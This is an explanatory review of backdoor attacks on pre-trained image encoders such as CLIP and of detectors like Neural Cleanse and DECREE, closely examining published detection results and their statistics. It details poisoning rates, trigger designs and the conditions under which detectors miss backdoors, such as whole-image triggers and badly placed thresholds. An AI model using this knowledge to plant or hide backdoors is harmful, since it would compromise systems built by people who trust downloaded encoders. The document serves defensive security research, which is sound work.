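# Testing Backdoored Pre-trained Encoders Against a Panel of Detectors

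## Pre-trained encoders, backdoors and what a detector can inspect

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, so other programs can use the embeddings instead of the pixels. Training a good encoder takes a lot of data and hardware, so most people who need one download a pre-trained encoder that someone else has published. This creates a security risk, because someone can hide a backdoor in the encoder, which is behaviour that appears only when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Any system that a user builds on the encoder may inherit the backdoor.

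Since 2021, researchers have published a series of backdoor attacks on pre-trained encoders, along with detectors meant to catch them. Papers on new attacks usually include tests with a few published detectors and report that none raised an alarm. The strength of that evidence depends on what each detector examined and what would have triggered it.

### How encoders learn and how people use them

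Self-supervised pre-training does not need the hand-made labels that older image classifiers learned from. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each image (one cropped, say, and one blurred) and trains the encoder to give both copies similar embeddings while pushing the embeddings of different images apart. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

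The same idea works with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Their system, CLIP, learns to give an image an embedding similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. The largest version with a ResNet image encoder (a standard network design) took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors, which partly explains why people download encoders instead of training their own.

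A user might want to sort photographs into ten classes, including ship and truck. STL-10, a research dataset used in many of these experiments, has ten such classes and 5,000 labelled training images. The user can run each labelled photograph through the encoder and train a small downstream classifier on the embeddings, which can be as simple as a linear one. A linear classifier trained on SimCLR's features reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, matching a standard network trained with labels throughout.

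With a CLIP-style encoder, the user can skip the training and use zero-shot classification instead. They write one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of a truck", and run the sentences through the text encoder. Each photograph then gets the class whose sentence embedding is most similar to its own. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

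### A ship that becomes a truck

Suppose an attacker has put a backdoor in the encoder. The attacker has picked a trigger, perhaps a white square in the bottom right corner, and an attack target, perhaps a photograph of a truck. The encoder handles ordinary photographs normally, but it gives any photograph with the white square an embedding close to the truck's.

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect with a picture of a ship. Without the square, the picture gets a ship-like embedding and the downstream classifier labels it a ship. Adding the square makes the embedding truck-like, and the classifier labels the picture a truck because it learned from the user's own clean photographs to associate embeddings in that region with trucks. Nobody has tampered with the classifier or its training data, and it works correctly, but the embedding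 it receives is wrong.

The attack target can also be text. If it is the caption "a photo of truck", the encoder gives the image of a ship with the trigger an embedding closer to that caption than to "a photo of ship", and the zero-shot user gets the same wrong answer.

The trigger pulls the embeddings of images that contain it closer together. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found that any two images with the trigger had a cosine similarity of about 0.78 in their backdoored CLIP model, whereas two natural images typically have about 0.1. Several detectors look for this clustering.

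A backdoor in an encoder does not always carry over to a classifier built on it. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) tried three truck photographs as the attack target. With one of them, the downstream classifier labelled 99.73% of triggered test images as trucks. With the other two, it labelled only 11.64% and 0.23% as trucks, because it did not recognise those two photographs as trucks. Carlini and Terzis also noticed that a backdoor could work against zero-shot classification but fail against a classifier trained on the same encoder's embeddings. Anyone who tests a detector on a backdoored encoder therefore first has to check that the backdoor works in the intended use.

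For testing detectors, the most important difference among triggers is whether they cover a small patch or the whole image, because many detectors search for something small and local. As a patch trigger, Jia and colleagues used a 10-by-10-pixel white square on 32-by-32 images, about a tenth of the picture, and a 50-by-50 square on larger images, about a twentieth. A whole-image trigger changes every pixel slightly, for instance with a faint blended pattern, a small shift in the image's frequencies or a slight warp. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists natural objects, such as a pair of glasses, as triggers.

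### Who plants the backdoor, and what the user is left with

The literature has settled on two attacker positions, data poisoning and training manipulation. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) states them in their current form.

A data-poisoning attacker can only add images to the data on which someone else trains an encoder. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who posts doctored images on public websites for a scraper to collect, and who needs no knowledge of the model. In their experiments, about 650 doctored images, or 0.5% of the training set, were enough. Carlini and Terzis needed a far smaller share against CLIP-style training, where poisoning 300 of 3 million image-text pairs (0.01%) gave a 50% success rate against zero-shot classification. The people who train the encoder have the data and could in principle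 look for the doctored images, but Saha and colleagues point out that inspecting a scraped collection by hand takes about as much work as labelling it.

An attacker who controls the training is in a much stronger position. Jia and colleagues describe both an untrustworthy provider who publishes its own backdoored encoder and a third party who adds a backdoor to a clean encoder and republishes it on a site such as GitHub. Such an attacker can also run every published detector on the encoder before releasing it, but has no access to the user's labelled photographs or the training of the downstream classifier.

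The person who wants to sort ships from trucks is in much the same position under either attacker. They have their own photographs, their own classifier, and either the encoder or, sometimes, only a paid service that returns embeddings. They usually have neither the pre-training data nor any record of the training, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *The Platonic Defense*, and they have no clean version of the encoder for comparison. They can download other public encoders and public images, and both of the 2026 detectors just mentioned take advantage of this.

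### What a detector can inspect

This leaves a detector with the encoder, a downstream classifier or a single input to work on.

Inspecting the encoder is the most direct option. One verdict covers every downstream task, and the defender does not have to guess what the attacker was targeting. But an encoder has no classes, so a detector cannot search classes such as "ship" and "truck" for a suspicious one. It must find some other sign of a backdoor in the embeddings.

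Older detectors built for ordinary image classifiers can run on a downstream classifier because it has classes. But the backdoor is visible in that classifier only if the attacker's target class is one of the user's classes. Feng and colleagues built three classifiers on one backdoored encoder, and the scanners they tried flagged only the one whose task included the target class. In the zero-shot case, there is no trained classifier to scan.

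The remaining option is to check each incoming image for a trigger instead of inspecting the models. This can be done using only the embeddings. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues compare the suspect encoder's embedding of an image with those of several trusted encoders, reasoning that independently trained encoders mostly represent an image's content in similar ways. However, the check has to run on every image and can catch a backdoor only once somebody uses it.

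The four detectors that attack papers most often run fall into these places as follows.

- Neural Cleanse inspects a downstream classifier, and looks for a class into which an unusually small pattern can push any image.
- DECREE, the detector of Feng and colleagues, inspects the encoder, and looks for a small pattern that gives all images nearly the same embedding.
- STRIP inspects a single input, by blending it with other images and checking whether the model's output still stays the same.
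- Grad-CAM also takes a single input and draws a heatmap of the regions that influenced the output most; its inventors meant it to explain classifiers, and its use as a backdoor test came later.

### Counting hits and misses

The numbers in this table are invented. A researcher has ten backdoored encoders and ten clean ones, builds a ship-and-truck classifier on one encoder of each kind, and runs a detector that gives every encoder a high, middle or low suspicion score.

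| Count | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images that the classifier labels correctly, out of 1,000 | 760 | 762 |
| Triggered test images that the classifier labels "truck", out of 1,000 | 990 | 100 |
| Encoders with a high score, out of 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Encoders with a middle score, out of 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Encoders with a low score, out of 10 | 1 | 7 |

The top two rows describe the attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that the classifier gets right. It is 76.0% with the backdoored encoder and 76.2% with the clean one, so a user who checked only accuracy would not notice the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class, truck. It is 99% with the backdoored encoder, against a baseline of 10% with the clean one. The baseline is not zero because a tenth of the test images really are trucks.

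These invented figures are close to real ones. On STL-10 with a truck as the attack target, Jia and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.73% against a baseline of 10.38%, and a clean accuracy of 76.18% against 76.14%. The baseline can be much higher. When they attacked a classifier for house-number digits, the clean encoder already sent 37.53% of triggered images to the attacker's class, which was the most common digit. A success rate of 40% on that task would therefore be almost no evidence that the attack worked.

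The other three rows describe the detector. It produces a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. If only a high score counts, the detector catches 6 of the 10 backdoored encoders and wrongly flags 1 of the 10 clean ones. Its true positive rate is 60% and its false positive rate 10%. If a middle score counts as well, the rates become 90% and 30%. The detector has not improved; somebody has moved the line. (Which side of the line is suspicious varies too. Neural Cleanse flags a classifier when its score is above 2, DECREE an encoder when its score is below 0.1.)

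For detectors that check single inputs, even a low false positive rate can cause many false alarms. If a service handles 100,000 ordinary photographs a day, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 1,000 of them.

AUROC measures a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored encoder gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Of the 100 such pairs in the table, the backdoored encoder scores higher in 75 and the two tie in 19, which gives (75 + 9.5) / 100, or about 0.85. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a badly placed published threshold, and a user with one encoder to check has to rely on that threshold.

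### What "no alarm" can mean

When an attack paper runs a detector on its own backdoored encoder and the score falls on the safe side of the threshold, the detector has missed one backdoored encoder. The backdoor may be well hidden, but the same score can have other causes.

A detector may find nothing because there is hardly any backdoor to find. Feng and colleagues tried two whole-image attacks from the literature on ordinary classifiers against encoders. The attack success rates were 10.23% and 10.02% on a ten-class task, which is what a clean encoder gives. A detector that reported no backdoor in those encoders would have been correct.

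The detector may also have failed. Jia and colleagues tested MNTD, which trains a further classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones, on ten clean and ten backdoored downstream classifiers. They trained 50 copies of the detector, which had an average accuracy of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.00. The simplest explanation is that each copy gave all twenty classifiers the same verdict. Jia and colleagues suspect this happened because their attack doesn't alter the training of the downstream classifier. If so, the result counts in the attack's favour. They also acknowledge that they trained MNTD on 200 clean and 200 backdoored examples, whereas its inventors used up to 2,048 of each. Either the attack's design or the smaller training set could explain the result. Running the same code on a backdoored classifier that MNTD is known to catch would help to show which is responsible.

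A detector may also work as designed but be the wrong one to use. DECREE assumes a patch trigger and a backdoor that succeeds almost every time. Feng and colleagues ran it on two backdoored encoders that each break one of these assumptions, and both scored around 0.23, well above the 0.1 threshold, which classifies them as clean. One had been attacked with CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole image. The other had been attacked with the method of Saha and colleagues, which uses a patch but succeeded less than 10% of the time in this test. DECREE missed the first because of the kind of trigger and, according to Feng and colleagues, the second because the backdoor was so weak.

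## Neural Cleanse on classifiers built from a backdoored encoder

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed a way to check an image classifier for a backdoor without knowing what the trigger looks like or which class the attacker chose. They designed it for users who download a trained classifier or pay someone else to train one. Because Neural Cleanse works class by class, it has to run on a downstream classifier rather than the encoder.

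### Searching for the smallest trigger

Suppose a classifier has learned to label any picture containing a white square "truck". The smallest change that makes it label every picture "truck" is then no larger than the square. Because "ship" has no such shortcut, making the classifier label every picture "ship" would require changing much more of each picture.

Neural Cleanse measures this for one class at a time. The search adjusts a pattern, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the pattern covers it:

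new pixel = (1 − mask) × original pixel + mask × pattern

It tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

classification error for the candidate class + λ × (sum of all mask values)

The error falls as the classifier assigns more of the user's clean images to the candidate class, and the other term falls as the mask shrinks. The sum of the mask values, called the mask's L1 norm, serves as a measure of its area. A solid 4-by-4 square has a norm of 16, a solid 10-by-10 square 100, and a mask covering a whole 32-by-32 image 1,024. The weight λ balances the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the final pattern moves more than 99% of the clean images into the class.

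The search then repeats for each remaining class, giving one norm per class. On a face classifier with 1,283 people, it took 14.6 seconds per class on average and 5.2 hours in total. Dropping unpromising classes early cut the total to 1.3 hours.

The recovered pattern does not have to match the attacker's trigger, because the detector uses only the pattern's size. In one face classifier, the real trigger was a 24-by-24 square with a norm of 576, and the search found a pattern in the same place with a norm of 171. In another, the real trigger had a norm of 3,481, and the search found a different-looking pattern elsewhere in the image, with a norm of 311.

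### From ten norms to one index

The remaining step is to decide whether one class has an unusually small norm. In an invented example, nine of a classifier's ten classes have norms of 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The table shows the anomaly index for two possible norms of the tenth class.

| Step | Tenth norm is 20 | Tenth norm is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the ten norms | 69 | 69 |
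| Distance of the tenth class from the median | 49 | 19 |
| Median of all ten such distances | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| That median × 1.4826 | 9.64 | 9.64 |
| Anomaly index (distance ÷ the line above) | 5.1 | 1.97 |

The median of the distances is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that one or two extreme values barely affect. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the norms are normally distributed. A class with an index above 2 is an outlier, but Neural Cleanse ignores outliers with large norms, since a class that is unusually hard to reach does not suggest a backdoor.

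Neural Cleanse flags the classifier by a wide margin when the tenth norm is 20 but passes it at 50, even though that class is still clearly the easiest to reach. The cutoff is about 49.7, so a norm of 49 would have given an index of 2.08 and the classifier would have been flagged.

A class's anomaly index depends on the norms of the other classes as well as its own. If the nine clean norms had been 40, 45, 52, 60, 70, 78, 90, 100 and 110, a tenth class with a norm of 20 would have had an index of only 1.35. It would have passed even though its norm was half the next smallest, because the clean norms vary so much. A classifier with only two classes, such as one that sorts ships from trucks, always passes. Both norms lie equally far from their median, so both get an index of 1 ÷ 1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the norms are.

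Neural Cleanse can also flag a clean classifier by chance. Wang and colleagues describe a class with an index above 2 as having a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but that figure applies to one class, and a classifier has many. If clean norms followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean classes would have norms low enough to be flagged, and a clean ten-class classifier would have roughly a one-in-five chance of containing at least one. Real norms may not follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide to how much weight to give an index slightly above 2.

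### What it caught in ordinary classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers for digits, traffic signs and faces. In four of them the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image, and in the other two the trigger covered 7%. All six had an anomaly index above 3. There were only five clean versions, because two of the backdoored models came from the same clean network. All five stayed below 2, both with the training set and in a repeat that used half of the test images instead. The detector also flagged some classes that had no backdoor inside the backdoored models, including 23 in the 1,283-person face classifier.

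They then enlarged the square on a classifier for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 categories. Once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the norm of the infected class no longer stood out from the others. The limit was 18% on MNIST, a ten-class set of handwritten digits, and 39% on the 1,283-person face classifier. They attribute these differences to how distinct the classes are. When classes are easy to confuse, even a clean class needs only a small mask, so the infected one stands out less.

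Neural Cleanse misses some backdoors. It searches for a trigger that moves images of every class, so it will not find one that works only on images from a single class; for that, the defender has to search each pair of classes separately. If the attacker infects many classes, the small norms stop being unusual, which happened on the traffic signs beyond 8 of the 43 classes. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) points out that Neural Cleanse and most of the detectors modelled on it assume a small, fixed pattern of pixels, which does not describe an image filter or a slight warp.

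None of these exceptions covers the standard BadEncoder attack. Its trigger, a fixed white square, works on images of every class and is well within the sizes that Neural Cleanse detected on ordinary classifiers with ten or more classes. So one would expect Neural Cleanse to have a fair chance of detecting it.

### The BadEncoder defence evaluation

Jia and colleagues pre-trained their encoders on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked each encoder to target one downstream task, either GTSRB, SVHN (house-number digits) or STL-10. For each task, they trained one classifier on the backdoored encoder and scanned it with Neural Cleanse, using its inventors' published code at the suggested settings and the task's test images as the clean data.

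The indices were 1.940 on GTSRB, 1.340 on SVHN and 1.251 on STL-10. All three are below 2, so the paper concludes that Neural Cleanse cannot detect the attack. The backdoor was certainly present, with a success rate above 98% on every task.

Three numbers can't support a conclusion this strong. On GTSRB the index was 1.940, only 0.06 below the threshold and about as close as the tenth class in the invented example. Jia and colleagues also did not scan a classifier built on a clean encoder. If a clean GTSRB classifier had scored 0.9, the result would have meant that the backdoor had raised the index and the threshold was wrong for this kind of model. If the clean classifier had also scored 1.9, the backdoor would have had almost no effect on the index. The published numbers are consistent with either case.

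The remark about distinct classes suggests one reason these classifiers might be hard to scan. The backdoored classifiers for digits, signs and faces that Wang and colleagues trained themselves were 95% to 99% accurate. The ones built on the CIFAR-10 encoders reached 82% on GTSRB, 76% on STL-10 and 69% on SVHN, so they confuse their classes much more often. Clean classes would then need smaller masks, so the infected class would stand out less. The evidence is mixed, because Neural Cleanse also caught two face classifiers that were about 71% accurate, but those had 2,622 classes, which helps the detector. None of these papers compares the mask norms of clean classes between the two kinds of classifier.

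The evaluation also included MNTD, whose accuracy on the downstream classifiers was 0.5, no better than guessing. MNTD trains a meta-classifier on example models, called shadow models, some clean and some backdoored. The defender feeds all of them the same set of images, and the meta-classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs. The training also tunes the images so that the outputs differ as much as possible. Here the defender had poisoned the training of the backdoored shadow models directly, so the meta-classifiers may have learned signs that never appear in a classifier trained cleanly on top of a backdoored encoder.

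The second MNTD experiment removed this mismatch by working on encoders. The defender knew the attack and had its code. They trained 200 clean shadow encoders on 2% of the pre-training images, then made a backdoored copy of each with BadEncoder, varying the trigger between 2 by 2 and 10 by 10 pixels. Fifty meta-classifiers judged six encoders, three clean and three backdoored, and averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.17.

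Jia and colleagues read this as slightly better than the result on classifiers, but the gain of 0.02 is only about an eighth of one encoder out of six. As they note, a meta-classifier's accuracy here can only change in steps of one sixth, which helps explain the large deviation. The experiment gives little reason to think that MNTD works on encoders, and it leaves open whether shadow encoders trained on so few images resemble a real one closely enough for the detector to learn from them. Improving on the experiment would take a lot of compute, since MNTD's full recipe needs about two thousand backdoored models and, as Feng and colleagues point out, producing just one backdoored encoder by contrastive training can take 48 hours.

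PatchGuard, the third defence in the evaluation, changes how a classifier reaches its answer to limit the influence of a patch in the image, rather than looking for backdoors. It relies on networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. A masking step then limits their effect on the answer. For a given patch size, PatchGuard can also compute a certified accuracy, which the classifier is guaranteed to keep whatever patch of that size someone adds.

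The certified accuracy was 0 on all three tasks, which means only that PatchGuard provided no guarantee. Jia and colleagues suspect that the bound is loose, since it allows for a different worst-case patch on every image while a backdoor uses the same patch throughout. The measured attack success rates did fall, to 56.34% on GTSRB, 59.89% on SVHN and 46.46% on STL-10, though the SVHN figure needs some care because of that task's high baseline. PatchGuard is therefore more effective than the certified figure suggests, but it is not a solution, since the attack still works about half the time. The results do not include accuracy on ordinary images with PatchGuard in place, so we can't tell how much accuracy would be lost on them.

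### One encoder, three classifiers

The three classifiers that Feng and colleagues built on one backdoored encoder bear on whether scanning a downstream classifier helps a user who does not know the attacker's target. The encoder was again pre-trained on CIFAR-10, and its attack target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN.

The table compares the three Neural Cleanse indices with those from the BadEncoder evaluation. "Present" means that the task's classes include the attacker's class.

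| Task | Jia and colleagues (a separate encoder for each task) | Feng and colleagues (one encoder for all tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 1.940, present | 1.49, absent |
| SVHN | 1.340, present | 2.18, present |
| STL-10 | 1.251, present | 1.23, absent |

Feng and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse raised an alarm only on SVHN. They also ran ABS, another classifier scanner, which stimulates individual neurons, builds candidate triggers from the ones that react and reports the best candidate's success rate. A classifier counts as backdoored if that rate is above 0.88. ABS gave 1.00 on SVHN, 0.44 on STL-10 and 0.36 on GTSRB, so it classified all three the same way as Neural Cleanse, but by a much wider margin.

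A user who builds a traffic-sign classifier on this encoder and scans it with both tools would get clean results, and could then pass the encoder on to someone building a house-number classifier.

The two clean results remain partly unexplained. A backdoored encoder gives all triggered images nearly the same embedding, so an STL-10 classifier should put most of them into the same class, even if that class is unrelated to the digit one. Neural Cleanse might have found that shortcut too. Feng and colleagues give no attack success rate for the two tasks without the target class, so it is hard to tell whether the triggered images spread over several classes or gathered in one that the detector missed.

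On STL-10, the index was 1.251 for a classifier in which the backdoor worked almost every time and 1.23 for one whose task did not include the attacker's class. This compares only two classifiers, each built from a different encoder, but on this task the index seems to have carried hardly any information about whether the attack was working.

### The disagreement on SVHN

SVHN is the only task that both teams scanned with the attacker's class present, and they got opposite results, with scores of 1.340 and 2.18. Their set-ups were similar. Feng and colleagues built their attacks with the code and target images that Jia and colleagues had released, and used the same white square as the trigger. Both teams trained the downstream classifier for 500 epochs (passes through the training images) and reached about 69% accuracy, and both attacks succeeded on at least 99% of triggered images.

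The two tests differed mostly in the ways any two runs do. Each team trained its own encoder and classifier, starting from different random numbers, and ran its own trigger search. Jia and colleagues used the test images for the search, while Feng and colleagues do not state which images, settings or encoder architecture they used in the three-classifier test. Any of these differences could change an index by a few tenths. Wang and colleagues averaged their indices over ten rounds when they studied the effect of trigger size, but neither encoder team averaged over repeated rounds.

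Feng and colleagues later ran Neural Cleanse on ten more backdoored encoders with the same SVHN target, in two network sizes, to compare the speed of several detectors (their wording is unclear about whether there were ten in all or ten of each size). It missed one. So the alarm at 2.18 was not a fluke, and Neural Cleanse usually flags an SVHN classifier built on an encoder of this kind. The verdicts may not conflict. If the detector catches nine such classifiers in ten, a team that scans only one has a one-in-ten chance of picking a miss and reporting that the detector failed.

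The speed comparison included no clean classifiers, which is a serious gap on SVHN. The attacker's class there is the most common digit, which has a high baseline even with a clean encoder. Because so many images are already assigned to that class, it probably needs only a small mask with or without a backdoor. If so, Neural Cleanse might also flag a clean SVHN classifier, and its nine or more detections would be weak evidence that it can find backdoors. Scanning ten classifiers built on clean encoders would have settled the question with little extra work, since a scan took between five and ten minutes and training a classifier took about an hour.

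The evidence so far favours Feng and colleagues on whether Neural Cleanse raises an alarm on SVHN, because they scanned more models. It is unknown whether the alarm means anything. For GTSRB and STL-10 with the attacker's class present, there is only one classifier per dataset, and one of the two scores almost exactly at the threshold.

### Nothing to scan in zero-shot use

Everything so far requires a trained classifier with a fixed list of classes. In zero-shot use, each photograph is only compared with sentences, so Feng and colleagues conclude that detectors such as Neural Cleanse do not apply.

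The sentences arguably define a kind of classifier. Jia and colleagues call it a zero-shot classifier and measure its accuracy and attack success rate as they do for any other. With a fixed set of sentences, the similarity between an image and each sentence could serve as a class score, and the trigger search could in principle run on those scores. Neither team tried this.

Even if the scan worked, its verdict would hold only for that list of sentences. Someone who scans the encoder with ten sentences about animals would be missing the attacker's class, like the STL-10 user above. The user can also change the list without training anything, and would then have to repeat the scan. With only two sentences, the index would always be 0.67.

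Jia and colleagues backdoored CLIP's image encoder and reached attack success rates between 99.82% and 100% in zero-shot use on the three tasks, but they tested defences only on classifiers and encoders from the CIFAR-10 experiments. A defender of a zero-shot system needs a detector that doesn't need classes, such as DECREE.

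## DECREE on 444 clean and backdoored encoders

DECREE needs no classes because it relies on a backdoor making the embeddings of triggered images cluster. Feng and colleagues measured this effect on 1,024 random CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding the trigger to all of them raised the average cosine similarity between their embeddings from 0.22 to 0.29 with a clean encoder, and from 0.24 to 0.99 with a backdoored one.

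A backdoored encoder maps images with the trigger to similar embeddings, in a region Feng and colleagues call a dense area. A small change to any image is enough to move its embedding there. A clean encoder has no such area, so making its embeddings of different images similar requires a larger change. DECREE measures how large that change has to be.

### One search for the whole encoder

Like Neural Cleanse, DECREE searches for a pattern and a mask, whose values run from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it). Neural Cleanse uses them to push images into one class at a time, whereas DECREE only requires the stamped images to have similar embeddings, wherever those embeddings end up. One search is therefore enough. It solves this problem:

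make the sum of all mask values as small as possible, while the average cosine similarity of the stamped images stays above 0.99

The average covers every pair of images in a batch, which for 128 images means 16,384 pairs. (This includes each image paired with itself, but those pairs make up less than 1% of the total.)

The paper defines the mask the other way round, so that 1 keeps the original pixel and 0 replaces it. Its formula minimises the sum of the mask values, which taken literally would favour the largest possible trigger. But the published norms show that the search minimises the part of the image that the pattern replaces.

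Every encoder gets a score, including clean ones, because a mask that covers the whole picture makes all images identical. To compare encoders that take images of different sizes, Feng and colleagues divide the norm of the inverted trigger by the largest norm that any input can have. They call the result the PL1-norm:

PL1-norm = norm of the inverted trigger ÷ largest possible norm of an input

DECREE divides the norm of an encoder's trigger by the largest norm possible at that image size, and flags the encoder if the resulting score is below 0.1. If each value is at most 1, the largest norm is 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 for a 32-by-32 colour image and 150,528 for a 224-by-224 one. One clean CIFAR-10 encoder needed a trigger with a norm of 472.7, which gives a score of 0.154. A backdoored encoder of the same kind needed only 143.7, which gives 0.047.

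DECREE's norms are not comparable with Neural Cleanse's, because DECREE counts each pixel three times, once per colour. A solid 10-by-10 square has a norm of 100 in Neural Cleanse and 300 in DECREE.

The score is also a poor estimate of the real trigger's size. In the CIFAR-10 example, the inverted trigger was about half as large as the attacker's white square. On 224-by-224 images, the attacker's 24-by-24 square had a norm of 1,728, or 0.011 of the maximum, but DECREE's inverted triggers had norms of about 8,000, or 0.05. DECREE still flagged both encoders correctly, because detection only requires the inverted trigger to be smaller than a clean encoder's.

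DECREE computes a single number for the whole encoder and has nothing inside the encoder to compare it with, whereas Neural Cleanse compares classes with each other. DECREE's accuracy therefore depends on whether 0.1 is the right threshold for that kind of encoder.

### The shadow dataset

The search needs ordinary images to stamp, which Feng and colleagues call the shadow dataset. The images need no labels and can come from the pre-training data or, if the defender has none of it, from somewhere else. Most of the tests used a sample of 1,000 images. DECREE does not seem to need that many, since the average score for one type of backdoored encoder was 0.037 with 1,000 images and 0.034 with 50.

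Feng and colleagues also tested DECREE without any pre-training data. They ran the search with STL-10 images on encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, with attack targets from the traffic-sign and house-number datasets. The scores of clean and backdoored encoders remained clearly separate.

This was a fairly easy version of the problem, because STL-10 and CIFAR-10 both contain photographs of everyday objects and share nine of their ten classes. The result is weak evidence of how well DECREE would work in harder cases, such as when a defender has to check an encoder for medical scans using ordinary photographs.

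Feng and colleagues also count their CLIP experiments as tests without the pre-training data, since OpenAI never published it. But they had fine-tuned the CLIP encoders on ImageNet before scanning them. The only image collections in the paper's code repository, *DECREE* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), are CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If the CLIP scans used ImageNet, as seems likely, the shadow dataset resembled the images the encoders had most recently trained on.

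### Results by attack type

The main evaluation covered 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. Feng and colleagues used a priority road sign, the digit one and a truck as attack targets, with 111 backdoored encoders for each. In some attacks on CLIP, the target was text made by putting "priority", "one" or "truck" into 18 sentences such as "a photo of a …".

| Pre-training data | Attack target | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders wrongly flagged |
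|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Image | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| ImageNet | Image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP's image-text pairs | Image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP's image-text pairs | Text | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | | 330 of 333 | 2 of 111 |

DECREE's true positive rate is 99.1% and its false positive rate is 1.8%. The paper's results table lists the same clean encoders three times, once beside each attack target, so adding up its columns gives 6 false alarms among 333 clean encoders instead of the actual 2 among 111. The rate is the same either way, but the evidence for it looks three times as large.

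DECREE is also fast. On 32-by-32 images, a scan took 16 seconds for a ResNet-18 encoder and 20 seconds for the larger ResNet-34. Neural Cleanse and ABS took minutes, plus the time to train a downstream classifier. Feng and colleagues report no scan times for 224-by-224 images.

These results apply to strong backdoors. When the attack target was an image, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose attack success rate in the targeted downstream classifier was at least 99%. This rule sensibly excludes failed attacks, but it also excludes backdoors that work half the time, which would still be dangerous. The 330 detections therefore don't show whether DECREE can detect them.

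The selection was more favourable to DECREE when the target was text. Carlini and Terzis had not released their code, so Feng and colleagues re-created the attack from its description and kept only the encoders with a z-score above 2.5. The z-score, which Carlini and Terzis introduced, measures how much more similar the embeddings of triggered images are to each other than those of ordinary images. DECREE looks for the same clustering, so the rule removed the encoders that DECREE was most likely to miss. The results include no attack success rates for the remaining encoders.

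Feng and colleagues also varied the trigger, averaging the score over five CIFAR-10 encoders for each version. Moving the white square to the centre or the opposite corner made little difference, with scores between 0.037 and 0.044. Two textured triggers gave even lower scores of 0.016 and 0.019. Enlarging the square from 5 by 5 to 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, raised the score from 0.012 to 0.049.

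Colour mattered more, with the white square averaging 0.037, a green one 0.082 and a purple one 0.081. These averages are all below the 0.1 threshold, but one of the five encoders that averaged 0.082 could still have been above it.

### The three misses

The three encoders DECREE missed were all CLIP encoders whose attack target was the word "one". Feng and colleagues explain that a text target consists of many sentences, so the triggered images cluster less tightly than they do around a single picture. That may be part of the reason, but attacks targeting "truck" and "priority" used the same sentences, and DECREE caught all 24 of those encoders. Something about the word "one" probably contributed, but the paper does not investigate it.

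The three encoders scored above the 0.1 threshold but below every clean CLIP encoder. Feng and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000 for CLIP. With 72 backdoored and 12 clean encoders, a single misordered pair out of 864 would have lowered the rounded figure to 0.999. The error was therefore in the threshold, not in the search's ranking of the CLIP encoders.

They correctly note that a slightly higher threshold would have caught these three, but they could see this only after scoring both groups. To set a better threshold in advance, a defender has to obtain and scan clean encoders of the same kind.

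### How much twelve clean encoders can show

DECREE raised no false alarms on the 12 clean CLIP encoders, but 12 is too small a sample to conclude that its false positive rate on such encoders is close to zero.

Suppose the true rate were 22%. Each clean encoder would then have a 78% chance of passing, and the chance that all 12 pass would be 0.78 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 5%. That is unlikely but quite possible. The usual convention is to rule out only those rates that would make the observed result less than 5% likely, so the highest rate p that remains possible satisfies

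(1 − p)^12 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

This is a one-sided 95% bound because it limits only how high the rate can be. The same calculation applies to misses. DECREE caught all 12 of the ImageNet encoders with the truck as their target, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22%.

DECREE raised 2 false alarms on the 111 clean encoders, which gives an upper bound of about 5.6% on its false-alarm rate. This figure pools several kinds of encoder, and two thirds of them are small CIFAR-10 models, so it may not match the rate for CLIP encoders, which is what someone who has downloaded one wants to know.

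The CLIP evidence may be even more limited. Feng and colleagues count 12 clean encoders for the image-target attack and another 12 for the text-target attack, but the clean example they show for each has the same norm, 25,205.1. This suggests that they used the same 12 encoders for both. If so, the study had 99 different clean encoders rather than 111.

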